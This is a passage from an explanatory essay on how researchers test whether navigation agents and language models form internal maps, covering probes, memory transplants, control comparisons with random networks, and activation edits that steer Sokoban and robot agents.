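| The dialogue during exploration | 50% | 53% | 20% |
| An ordered list of places seen and routes taken | 92% | 75% | 82% |
| A graph of which places connect | 92% | 32% | 33% |
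| A map with estimated positions | 93% | 43% | 45% |

Many of GPT-5.2's mistakes with the dialogue record were failures to use information it had, because the dialogue contained the observations behind the other records. A researcher who tested it only with the dialogue might have concluded that it had learned little about the streets. Format made an even bigger difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, which chose the shortest route 23% of the time with the dialogue and 88% with the graph. Different ways of exploring barely changed the models' overall scores.

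It's less clear how much of the improvement is due to the models. Organising scattered observations into a graph is a large part of making a map, and the memory system did that for them. The ordered list also included the exact routes between landmarks, always the shortest available, so the models may have been able to look up some answers.

The graph made GPT-5.2 worse at directions for a different reason. It recorded connections but not which way the streets run, so the model couldn't recover that information. When Wei and colleagues supplied the dialogue alongside the graph, the model's score for directions returned to 53%, and its score for routes stayed high at 85%.

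The models were also not told to reason before answering. With the ordered list as its memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 56% of all questions right, and 74% when the prompt told it to choose a plan, produce several answers and pick the best. GPT-5.2 improved only from 78% to 81%, so lack of reasoning seems to explain more of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors than of GPT-5.2's.

Choosing from a list of routes is easier than finding a shortcut. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) included a proper shortcut test in SPACE, a set of tests of spatial ability. The model watches a walkthrough that takes detours to a goal, then has to get there by a shorter route that the walkthrough never showed. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best result, an SPL of 26.6 out of 100, with a text version of the maze. It scored 6.4 with first-person images.

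SPACE also includes a control in which the walkthrough shows the shortest route and the model only has to repeat it. GPT-4o scored 27.5 on the text version of this control, almost the same as on the shortcut test. A model that can't reliably repeat a route it has just seen will probably fail to take a shortcut whether or not it has a map, so its low shortcut score is weak evidence that it lacks one. However, Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked that the models understood their inputs, and the models also scored close to chance on separate questions about directions, so poor spatial knowledge remains a plausible part of the explanation.

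These models date from 2024. Newer ones that reason before answering navigate better, according to *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), which tested models in grid worlds. Conventional chat models, even large ones, explored competently but almost never reached a specified target. GPT-5 hit few or no walls on the way to its target.

Some of the weaker models had a bias towards moving right, which often trapped them in the upper right corner. Giving the models five worked examples usually reduced the bias, but it made one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, much worse at navigation. In a shortcut test, a model with this bias would tend to find openings on the right and miss those on the left, whatever it knew about the maze. Repeating each test in a mirror image of the maze would expose the bias.

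Researchers can also have a model write down its map as it explores, as *Theory of Space* (2026) did with GPT-5.2, and compare the map with the true layout. If the map includes the passage and the model still takes the longer route, ignorance of the layout is a poor explanation, though the model may not use the map when it chooses its moves.

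## What does a map decoded from an agent's memory show?

Most navigation agents can't write out a map on request, as a language model can, so researchers have to look for one in their internal activity. The best-known attempt is by Wijmans and colleagues, whose blind agents reached 95.1% of their goals with an SPL of 62.9. These agents sensed only their own movement, so anything their memory held about a particular building came from where they had moved and where they had got stuck.

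### The memory transplant

A blind agent's memory is a list of 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues gave this list to another agent:

1. The first agent starts at S with an empty memory and finds its way to the goal, T.
2. The researchers copy its memory at the moment it stops at T.
3. They place a second agent with the same design at S, facing the way the first agent faced when it stopped, and load the copied memory.
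4. The second agent travels to T.

The second agent trained separately, on trips that each began with a memory from the first agent. The test buildings were new to both agents, so anything the second agent knew about a particular building at the start must have come from that memory.

The second agent scored an SPL of 85.0, 22 points more than the first, but this difference overstates the value of the memory. The second agent could only repeat trips that the first had finished, so the researchers left out the 5% on which the first agent failed. Failed trips score zero, so leaving them out would by itself raise the first agent's average to 62.9/0.951, or about 66.

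A fairer comparison for the second agent is with agents that had the same training and took the same trips without a useful memory. Some started with a memory of all zeros. Others received the memory of a randomly weighted, untrained network that the researchers had moved along the first agent's path. Both kinds did about equally well, and the agents with the real memory beat them by about 13 points in SPL and 4 points in success rate. If every trip succeeded and all were equally efficient, a 13-point gain in SPL would shorten the average path from about 1.39 to 1.18 times the shortest possible length.

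The untrained network is an important control because even a random recurrent network retains traces of its inputs, which here included the agent's exact position at every step. Those traces did not measurably help the second agent, so the gain depended on how the first agent had learned to store its experience.

### A map or a tidied-up route?

Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent's memory contains an implicit map. They use "map" to mean any spatial representation that supports intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and they acknowledge that O'Keefe and Nadel's definition requires more. Almost any memory that shortens the second trip would meet the broader definition. It is harder to show that the memory records how places are related in a way that would let the agent work out routes to other places.

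A simpler possibility is that the memory holds a compressed version of the first route. Suppose the first agent walks 10 metres east along a corridor, makes an 8-metre round trip into a side room, and then walks 10 metres north to the goal, for a total of 28 metres. A record of just three points, (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 10), would let the second agent make the trip in 20 metres. If the corridor is the only way through, the SPL rises from 71 to 100, though the record contains nothing about the rest of the building.

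Wijmans and colleagues marked excursions like this by hand in 216 trips and found at least one in 62% of them. The average excursion took 101 steps and covered 8.2 metres. Second agents with the real memory skipped far more of these excursions than the control agents did.

The first agent's memory also seems to lose information about the excursions. The researchers trained networks to predict from the current memory where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the memory came from a different trip. The errors were larger for positions on an excursion. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that this forgetting partly explains the second agent's shortcuts. We would also expect such forgetting if the memory held a compressed route.

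They have some evidence that the memory contains more than that. On trips where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent strayed from the first agent's path by an average of 0.32 metres on the way to the goal and 0.55 metres on the way back. They infer that the memory includes guesses about unvisited space, for example that an agent can cut across a room instead of following two of its walls.

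These distances are small, given that a single forward step covers 0.25 metres. If the corridor in the example were an open room and the second agent walked straight from (0, 0) to (10, 10), its average distance from the old path would be 2.5 metres. With an average of 0.32 metres, the second agents probably stayed close to the old path most of the time, though the average could hide a few real crossings. The second agent also receives the goal's coordinates, so when nothing is in the way, it can leave the old path just by heading for the goal.

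The memory was equally useful for the reverse trip, from T back to S. This is evidence that the memory isn't a recording of movements for the second agent to replay, since the same turns in the same order would lead somewhere else. But a list of positions works just as well backwards, so the result doesn't show whether the memory holds a compressed route or a map. The reverse trip can also be easy because the agent can make progress by turning round and walking forward. In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues took away the second agent's readings of its position and heading. It still completed many trips of up to 5 metres, and did better on the reverse trips.

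All the reported trips ran between S and T. A more decisive test would send the second agent to a place that the first agent passed during an excursion, or close a doorway on the old route. A map of the building would help in both cases, unlike a compressed route. Lampinen and colleagues' agents were poor at finding objects they had passed but never sought, which is some reason to expect the transplanted memory to help less with other destinations.

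Even if the memory holds a map, the transplant doesn't show that the first agent used it. The second agent had learned to read such memories during its own long training. The first agent's memory is also most complete at the end of the trip, when the agent has no more decisions to make. Its policy needed a long memory, but perhaps only to record collisions and failed attempts.

The researchers could let the first agent keep its memory and repeat the trip itself. A clear improvement would show that its own policy can use what it has stored, but failure to improve would show little because none of its training trips began with a full memory.

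### Drawing the floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a large network to draw a floor plan from the first agent's final memory. It marked the cells of a 96-by-96 grid as free or blocked, and the researchers considered only cells within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. They scored each drawing by its overlap with the true plan. For the free cells, this is

overlap = cells free in both plans / cells free in at least one plan

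Suppose 100 cells are free and the network marks 100 cells as free. It must get 49 of its 100 marks right to score 32.5%, the average for the trained agents' memory, and about 22 right to score 12.5%, the average for an untrained network's memory.

The drawings relied partly on general knowledge of buildings. When an agent had walked close to one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions require this knowledge as well as the memory. General knowledge can't explain the 20-point gap, because the network that read the untrained memory could learn just as much about buildings.

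However, a better record of the path might explain it. Everywhere the agent walked is free, and every collision marks an obstacle. A powerful network could turn a list of positions and collisions into a reasonable floor plan even if the agent had never combined them. To check this, the researchers could train the same network on such a list. If its drawings were as good as those from the memory, there would be no reason to think the memory contained more.

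Agents with a depth camera produced a confusing result:

| Measure | Trained agent's memory | Untrained network's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, blind agents | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Overlap, sighted agents | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Balanced accuracy, sighted agents | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The last column shows that the sighted agents' map overlap is slightly worse than an untrained network's. Without that comparison, the sighted agents would seem to have better maps than the blind ones, although the researchers tested the two groups in different buildings.

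Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of free and blocked cells that the drawing gets right, so guessing scores 50%. The trained agents do better than the untrained network on this measure. The two measures can disagree because overlap scores are higher for drawings that mark nearly everything as free. If 43% of the cells were free, a drawing that marked every cell free would score 43% for overlap but only 50% for balanced accuracy. The untrained network's scores are close to those figures, so its higher overlap may mean very little. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that there is no convincing evidence either way. They add that sighted agents may keep a sparser record, such as a graph of connected places, because the camera can fill in the details. A transplant couldn't settle the question, since these agents already take nearly the shortest path, leaving a second agent little to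 improve.

Other researchers have found spatial information in sighted agents. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agents' activity contained information about which nearby locations were reachable, whether the target was visible and how far the agent had come from its starting point. But an agent doesn't need a map to represent reachable floor that it can currently see. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) reports that the activity of a recurrent agent trained in mazes was closely aligned with the paths it took. However, activity that controls movement will tend to match it whether or not the agent has a map.

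### How a probe can find a map that isn't there

A probe with enough adjustable weights can fit almost anything. With 3,072 inputs, even a linear probe can fit any set of yes-or-no labels for up to 3,073 memories, unless the memories happen to line up in special ways. Its accuracy on its training examples is therefore no evidence of a map, and researchers have to test it on new ones.

The probe needs to be tested in buildings it wasn't trained on, because new moments in the same building can't show whether the floor plan is in the agent's memory. Suppose an agent's memory contains only its current position, copied from its input. A probe trained in one building can learn that there is a wall just north of (4, 7) and correctly report it whenever the agent returns there. The floor plan is then in the probe's weights, not in the agent's memory. In a new building, the probe could rely only on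 what it had learned about buildings in general. Wijmans and colleagues tested all their floor-plan drawings in buildings that were new to the probe.

If the agent lives in a single building, researchers can use a control task instead. They randomly label every location red or blue and train the same kind of probe to read the labels from the agent's memory. Because the labels are random, the agent can't have represented them. If the probe gets 90% of the colours and 92% of the walls right, it could have memorised nearly all the walls it got right. If a simpler probe gets 55% of the colours and 88% of the walls right, that is much better evidence that the memory represents walls.

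Searching many units can also produce false positives. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who checked 3,072 units for a link with position at the usual 5% threshold would expect about 154 to pass by chance.

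Correcting for the number of tests solves that problem, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a harder one. A network with random weights can contain real information about its input. After a language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews, a simple probe could classify them as positive or negative better than chance. The model had learned nothing about opinions, but its random weights had preserved differences in wording between the reviews.

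A probe should therefore score higher on the trained network than on the same network with random weights, and higher than guessing. Suppose researchers probe a trained agent and 19 copies of its network with random weights, and the trained agent scores highest. If training made no difference, this would happen one time in 20. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a test of this kind eliminated some probe findings and made others much smaller. It also recommends comparisons with partly trained networks, which can show whether a representation appeared only as the network learned its task.

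None of these controls can show whether the agent's memory holds a map or a compressed route. Either may allow a probe to find the nearby walls and may help a second agent on the same trip.

### Place-like units in networks that never navigate

Neuroscientists often take cells that fire in particular places as a sign that the brain contains a map. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for similar units in networks designed to recognise objects, where there was no reason to expect them. They moved a virtual camera around a square area in a simulated laboratory, took 24 views from each of 289 places and fed the images to the networks. Some of the networks had been trained on photographs, and others had random weights.

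Linear probes trained on 30% of the places could estimate the camera's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall at the remaining places. Their errors were far smaller than those from guessing, even when the network's weights were random. Many units, including some in random networks, also met standard criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells (which fire near the edge of an area).

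The likely reason is that views from neighbouring places look alike, and even a random network tends to respond similarly to similar images. A single picture of a distinctive room is therefore enough to show where the camera is, but not how that room connects to the next one, which an agent would need to know to plan a route between them.

Luo and colleagues then removed the most place-like units and trained new probes on the rest. Position was about as easy to decode as after removing the same number of units at random. Removing the units that the probes relied on most reduced accuracy more, but the probes could still estimate position from the remaining units. Information about position was spread widely across the networks.

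This doesn't tell us whether a navigating agent needs such units. The networks had no policy, so the researchers could measure only the effect on a probe. A reviewer whose comments appear with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* made this objection and argued that testing the need for these units would require damaging them while a network was navigating. Banino and colleagues' agent did navigate, and silencing its most grid-like units hurt performance more than silencing random ones.

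The reviewers also pointed out differences from real brains. Most of the place-like units depended on the camera's heading as well as its location, unlike many cells in rats, and a rat's spatial cells keep working in the dark. Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. That null hypothesis is useful for artificial agents, because place-like units in an agent are evidence of a map only if they are more common or more precise than in an untrained network that receives the same input.

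### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can also miss a map that exists, often because it tests for the wrong description. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) discusses an example from Othello-GPT. Linear probes for whether each piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. The network did represent the board, but relative to the player about to move.

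Similarly, an agent in a maze might record in its memory that there is an opening on its left, while a researcher trains a linear probe to detect an opening to the north. Left is north when the agent faces east, but south when it faces west. A linear probe gives "opening on the left" the same weight in both cases, so it can't be right in both. The probe could fail even though the memory records both the opening and the agent's heading, and a policy could combine them.

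Some representations aren't linear. Lee and colleagues give the example of language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Heading is also circular. A linear probe that tries to predict the angle in degrees will be inaccurate near north, where the number jumps from 359 to 0 although the direction has hardly changed. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle avoids the jump.

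The probe may also miss a layout that the agent has stored in its weights. An agent trained in a single building can store the layout there and retrieve only the part it needs at each step. Decoding its memory would then recover very little of the whole floor plan.

When a probe fails to find a map, researchers can try other descriptions, other layers and more powerful probes. Each extra attempt is another chance of a false discovery, so they should make the same attempts on untrained networks. A single failure is weak evidence that the agent has no map, but a map becomes less likely if a series of well-chosen probes all do no better on the trained agent than on untrained networks.

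### Reading the value estimate

An agent's value estimate, its prediction of the reward still to come, is another possible source of evidence. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined this estimate in an agent that plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They froze the agent, changed one thing in what it observed and recorded how the value estimate changed.

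In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. If the value estimate reflects this rule, it should be highest when both are present. Naderi and colleagues compared the estimates for both items, the diamond alone, the pickaxe alone and neither in 3,483 situations. The estimate for both items was the highest in 95.6% of them, compared with the 25% expected from a random ranking.

All 3,483 situations came from just before the agent collected its first diamond, so its policy acted on the rule in every one of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent's value estimate contained knowledge that its policy lacked, even though the same agent collected a diamond in only 35% of its games.

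Another explanation for at least part of the low success rate is that the agent walked into lava in 69% of games. Late in a game, it had few rewards left to gain and would lose some as its health declined, whereas lava ended the game without a penalty. Another agent, trained with a penalty for dying, did not do this and collected diamonds more often. During training, the value estimate also began to reflect the rule about diamonds as the policy became successful at collecting them.

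The rule about diamonds is not a floor plan either. This agent has no memory and sees only part of its surroundings. But the method would suit a shortcut test. A researcher could stop an agent at a junction, edit its observation so that a closed passage appears open, and compare the value estimates before and after. If the estimate rises and the agent still takes the old route, the value branch represents the passage as useful but the policy does not use it.

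If the estimate doesn't rise, the result is ambiguous, because even an agent that has learned exactly where the passage leads could produce it. The value branch learns to predict the reward the agent will get if it keeps following its current policy. If that policy never uses the passage, opening it doesn't change the future reward, so an accurate estimate should stay the same.

Knowledge used for the value estimate can be missing from the policy. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose policy and value estimate shared most of a network with agents that had a separate network for each. It measured how much information each network's activity contained about various properties of a set of video games. One property was which situations follow one another, which is close to what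 an agent needs for a map of connected places. The separate policy network had 96% less of this information than the shared network, and the separate value network had 324% more.

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the reason with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent needs to know only whether to accept or reject the part in front of it to act well, but knowing which parts are coming next also helps it predict its future reward. Likewise, a policy that has learned to turn left at a certain corner doesn't need to represent what lies beyond that corner.

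In the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, the policy and the value estimate share a memory, and training adjusts it to serve both. Some of the layout a probe finds there may therefore exist because it helps predict reward, while the policy relies on something simpler, such as the direction of the goal. If an agent has separate policy and value networks, a map in the value network has no direct effect on its route after training, so researchers who want to explain its choices should probe the policy network.

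## How can one tell whether the policy acts on the decoded map?

To learn whether a policy uses the open passage that a probe decodes from the agent's memory, a researcher has to edit that memory and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

### Moving a wall in memory

Suppose again that the agent can take a 70-metre corridor or a 50-metre passage, but that a door halfway down the passage is sometimes shut. The agent can't see the door from the platform. It found the door shut on an earlier trip, so it now sets off along the corridor. A probe can read the door's state from the agent's memory. The researcher returns the agent to the platform and changes "shut" to "open" in its memory without changing its observations. If the policy uses this information, the agent should take the passage.

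The experimenter has to predict which new route the agent will take, because an agent that stops or wanders may only be confused. The door also has to be out of sight, or the agent may correct its memory at the next step.

The edit must also describe a change that would alter the agent's route if it really happened. An agent that prefers the corridor even after finding the door open will still prefer it after the edit, whether or not it has a map. For that agent, a better edit is to mark the corridor as blocked. If the agent then goes down the passage when it remembers the door as open, but not when it remembers the door as shut, its policy can use what it knows about the door. Without that comparison, we couldn't rule out that the agent was just heading for the food.

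### Erasing, swapping and pushing

Researchers can erase information from an agent's activity, swap in activity recorded in another episode, or shift the activity along the direction a probe reads.

A small example shows how pushing works. Suppose a linear probe estimates how many metres ahead the next opening is. It multiplies two numbers in the memory, *h* = (1, 1), by the weights *w* = (3, 4) and adds the results, which gives 7. To move the opening to 12 metres, the researcher calculates

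new *h* = *h* + (12 − 7) × *w* / (3² + 4²) = (1, 1) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 1.8)

and the probe now reads 3 × 1.6 + 4 × 1.8 = 12. The reading is bound to change, so only the agent's behaviour counts as evidence.

The researcher could erase the distance by subtracting the part of *h* that the probe reads. But the probe would then read 0 metres, and the policy might respond as if the opening were directly in front of the agent. Swapping avoids such artificial values, but it transfers everything that differed between the two episodes, which may include the agent's position and heading as well as the state of the door.

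| Method | If the route changes as predicted | If nothing changes | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | The policy needed something in the erased activity | The policy doesn't need it, or has another copy | Erase an equal amount at random |
| Swap | The swapped activity carries something that differed between the episodes | The difference is stored elsewhere, or the observation restores it | Swap from an episode with the door in the same state |
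| Push | The policy responds to the direction that the probe reads | The policy uses another direction or layer, or the push was the wrong size | Push equally far in random directions |

All three methods also need a check that unrelated behaviour survives. After an edit to the door, the agent should still avoid walls it can see and reach goals that don't lie beyond the door. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier standards for such edits, which should be complete, affecting all of the targeted information, and selective, leaving other information alone.

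### From readable to steerable

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, distinguish three claims that people may be making when they say a network represents something. For the door, they would be:

- *Weak decodability*: a linear probe reads the state of the door accurately on new trips similar to those in its training data.
- *Strong decodability*: the same probe, without retraining, is still right after the researcher changes the world, for instance by shutting a door that was always open in the training data.
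- *Steerability*: pushing the activity until the probe reads "open" makes the agent act as it would if the door really were open.

A probe that has learned to output "open" whenever the agent stands on a certain platform meets only the weak standard. Steerability is a different requirement. After the edit, the agent has to act as it does when the door is really open, not just change its behaviour.

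Bhardwaj and colleagues applied these standards to π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Its simulated tasks included putting a named fruit on a plate. They decoded task progress, defined as the fraction of the task's time remaining, rather than a map.

A linear probe predicted progress with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. But when the researchers named a different fruit in the instruction and kept the images the same, the probe's output barely changed, so it had probably relied on the images alone. They then trained a probe on a later layer, adding examples with swapped instructions that they labelled as showing no progress. This probe responded to the swap, but its *R*² on ordinary trips was only 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability. It is weaker evidence than their definition requires, because the probe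 was trained on the kind of change used to test it.

After the instruction changed, the robot still reached for the fruit in the original instruction in all ten trials, even though a probe could read the change from the model's activity.

To test whether progress is steerable, Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the activity in the first layer so that the probe's estimate of task progress rose by 20 percentage points. Probes on the later layers showed no change, and the robot's movements did not become more like those of the later stage. The researchers conclude that progress isn't steerable, but they acknowledge that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift.

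### Steering a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* found that shifting a Sokoban agent's memory along a probe's direction changes the route the agent takes. The memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each square, one linear probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way.

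The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short route or a long one. Without edits, it takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route. They added the direction for the correct move to the first square of the long route until the agent reached that square. They did the same for the route of a box in another 200 levels. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

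| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random pushes were about as large as the others and also often sent the agent the long way. Without this control, the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer would look more impressive than it is. Results varied widely among the five random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so a single random direction would have been a poor control.

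Weak pushes had little effect, and very strong ones also failed, probably because they produced network activity unlike any that occurred during training.

Some edits improved the agent's play, which general damage can't explain. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent will need later. The agent normally fails all of these levels, but it solves most of them if researchers make it wait a few steps before moving, which gives it more time to plan. Editing its plan so that it would enter the corridor, or push the box out of the way, let it solve some of them without waiting. In the second layer, edits to the agent's own path worked well, but edits to the box's path did no better than random ones. In the third layer, the box edits worked much better than the agent edits. A researcher who had edited only the box's path in the second layer would have wrongly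 concluded that the agent didn't use the box's path.

These probes decode a plan rather than a map, and the agent does not need to remember walls because it sees the whole board at every step. But the researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent found the rest of the way itself. This is good evidence that the decoded plan guides whole routes, not just the next move.

### Inside the plan

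In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design in more detail. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory, each a grid laid out like the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, activity marked where the agent or a box would move later.

To test whether the network needed these stored plans, the researchers replaced the value in each of the 59 path channels with one recomputed from the latest observation alone, which removed anything carried over from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

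Then, using a set of 10,000 moves, they edited the activity to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take.

| What they edited | Edits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Channels that broadcast the next move | 99.7% |
| Channels for the box's path | 86.3% |
| Probe direction for the box's path | 82.5% |
| Channels for the agent's path | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for the agent's path | 20.7% |

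Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the path, which made edits along the probes' directions less effective. The channels for the agent's path scored low partly because they have no effect while the agent is pushing a box. For the other agent, researchers edited many squares, repeatedly, in levels designed for the purpose, so its success rates above 90% aren't directly comparable with the 20.7%.

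The highest score in the table is the least informative about maps because it comes from changing a channel that holds only the next move. That channel is close to the network's output, so changing it would redirect almost any agent, including one that acts from habit.

Another experiment came closer to moving a wall. In this network, walls produce negative activity in the path channels. When a planned path runs into a wall, the negative activity spreads back along the path and erases it, which allows another plan to replace it. In one level, the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall, although the wall was still in its input.

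They repeated this at moments in 512 levels when part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative value. Flipping the value preserved the neighbouring part of the plan in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold plans for the more distant future, and in 48.9% for channels that hold moves up to about ten steps ahead. These results concern the plan inside the network, not the route the agent took.

The researchers also found that the network extends possible paths a little at a time and usually chooses the first to connect a box to a target, rather than comparing their lengths. In one level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, they started the network with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. An agent like this could ignore a shortcut that opens when its longer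 plan is nearly complete, even though it would have chosen the shortcut if it had planned from scratch.

An intervention can also reveal competence that a failure hides. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. On large boards, its plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. The network already had a method that could find these longer routes, but the signal was too weak.

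### Agents that have to remember

Jin and Jia intervened on the memory of an agent that does have to remember the layout, because it sees only the 3-by-3 area around itself in a 10-by-10 maze. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact and tries again. It typically took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they inserted memory activity that corresponded to the best route, the agent typically took about 50 steps.

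They had also identified the combinations of memory values that varied most closely with the shape of the agent's paths. If they kept these combinations from the inserted activity and randomised the rest, the agent still settled in about 50 steps. If they randomised these and kept the rest, it took about 250 again. (The paper's introduction says that disturbing these combinations doubles path length and halves success, but the results section gives no figures for either.)

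The useful information was therefore in the part of the memory that matched the paths. This information may have been a stored route instead of a map, as with the memory transplant between blind agents. To find out, the researchers could insert the same activity and then block the best route or move the goal. They could also insert activity from a different maze, which would show whether the agent had gained knowledge of the original maze or had only switched from exploring to repeating a route.

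*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) reports 262 trips by a wheeled robot in a real building. The robot had a camera and depth sensors, and it received the goal's coordinates and estimates of its own position. From the robot's memory, a probe could draw a map of the 3-by-3-metre area around it, and these maps matched the building well. The researchers tested the effect of wiping the whole memory, but they didn't edit the map.

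| When they wiped the memory | Trips that reached the goal | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 32.3 |
| Within 2 metres of the goal | 100% | 63.3 |
| Near the goal and every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9 |
| Near the goal and every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9 |
| Near the goal and every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9 |

Each time the researchers wiped the robot's memory, they redefined the goal relative to its new starting point, so it could still work out which way to go. Wiping the memory near the goal helped, because the robot otherwise tended to stop too early. Wiping it throughout the trip hurt performance, because the robot lost track of where it had been and got stuck. But even with a wipe every three seconds, it reached three-quarters of its goals, so most of these trips can't have required a map built up along the way. The differences between intervals are small, and each condition had at most 20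 trips.

Janny and colleagues also compared the robot's choices with those of a planner that had the floor plan. The two tended to agree near doors. On one trip, where the walking distance was much longer than the straight line, the robot failed every time. The researchers found no evidence of correct long-range plans and described "tunnel vision", in which the robot committed to long routes that a person would quickly have rejected. We would expect this from an agent that heads toward the goal and deals with walls as it meets them, even if a map of its immediate surroundings can be decoded from its memory.

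### Why reading and steering can disagree

Information can drive a network's output even when it is hard for a probe to read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts shapes in simple images, which it processes as a grid of patches. They took pairs of images that shared a shape but had different totals, and copied the activity for that shape's patch from one image to the other. In the middle layers, this often changed the network's answer to the total for the image the activity came from, although probes read the total from such patches poorly. In the final layers, probes read it with over 90% accuracy, but copying no longer affected the answer. The layer where a probe reads a map best may therefore be the wrong one to edit.

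Tiwari and colleagues found a related mismatch in a language model that they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They divided its activity into 16,384 components and removed 16 at a time. Removing the components most closely aligned with a truth probe flipped 6.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing components that also ranked high on a separate measure of influence over the answer flipped 12.1%, even though this removed less than half as much activity. Removing random components flipped 0.8%. The model always gave a valid answer, so the flips weren't caused by a general breakdown. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%, so the direction did matter, but the components closest to it were not the most influential.

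For similar reasons, worse performance after an ablation doesn't by itself show that an agent has a map. The erased activity might have held the direction of the goal, a record of recent collisions or the agent's estimate of its own position, all of which would help an agent without a map. A more selective ablation would erase only whether the door is open. If the agent then tried shut doors as often as open ones, but still reached goals elsewhere as easily as before, that would be much better evidence that it had been using that part of a map.

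A null result can mislead because networks often store the same information in several places. If a researcher edits one copy, the others may restore the original value. Taufeeque and colleagues' network has up to six channels for a single direction of box movement, spread over its layers. One reason is that each operation can move information by only one square, so a plan spreads faster when several layers are used. The cheese-tracking network also seems to have had copies that the researchers didn't find.

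Researchers can check whether an edit persists by probing the later layers, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did. Their edit had disappeared by the next layer, so the null result is little evidence about whether the policy would have used the information if it had arrived. They could try again by editing every layer at every step. Suppose a navigation agent normally takes a passage when it has found the door open, and the probe keeps decoding "open" from its later layers after such an edit. If the agent still takes the corridor instead, its policy is probably not using what the probe decodes.

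## Does a map that the policy never uses count as competence?

An agent whose memory contains an accurate floor plan, but whose policy ignores it, will fail a shortcut test. Calling this a false negative assumes that competence means holding the information. If competence means being able to navigate by the map, the agent lacks it and the result is correct.

Three hypothetical agents show where the definitions differ. Each has learned its way around a building with 20 rooms, and a linear probe can decode the whole floor plan from the agent's activity. In the test, each has to reach the library through a passage it has never used, and all three fail.

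- The *specialist* practised finding 15 of the rooms. It plans new routes to them when researchers open or close doors, and editing its map changes its route as predicted. It can't find the other five rooms, including the library, although its map shows where they are.
- The *quick learner* ignores its map at first. After ten demonstrations of other trips in the building, it finds short routes everywhere, including to the library.
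- The *courier* has a policy that never responds to its map. Only the researchers' probe can read the map, along with a second agent that trained on such memories, as in the transplant between blind agents.

### Knowledge that something else masks

Chomsky and Firestone treat competence as underlying knowledge, and by that definition all three agents might seem competent. But people who would never say Chomsky's clumsy sentence can still interpret it, so they do use the rule that their speech doesn't show. The specialist is like these speakers because it uses its map on other trips, while the courier is unlike them because it never uses its map.

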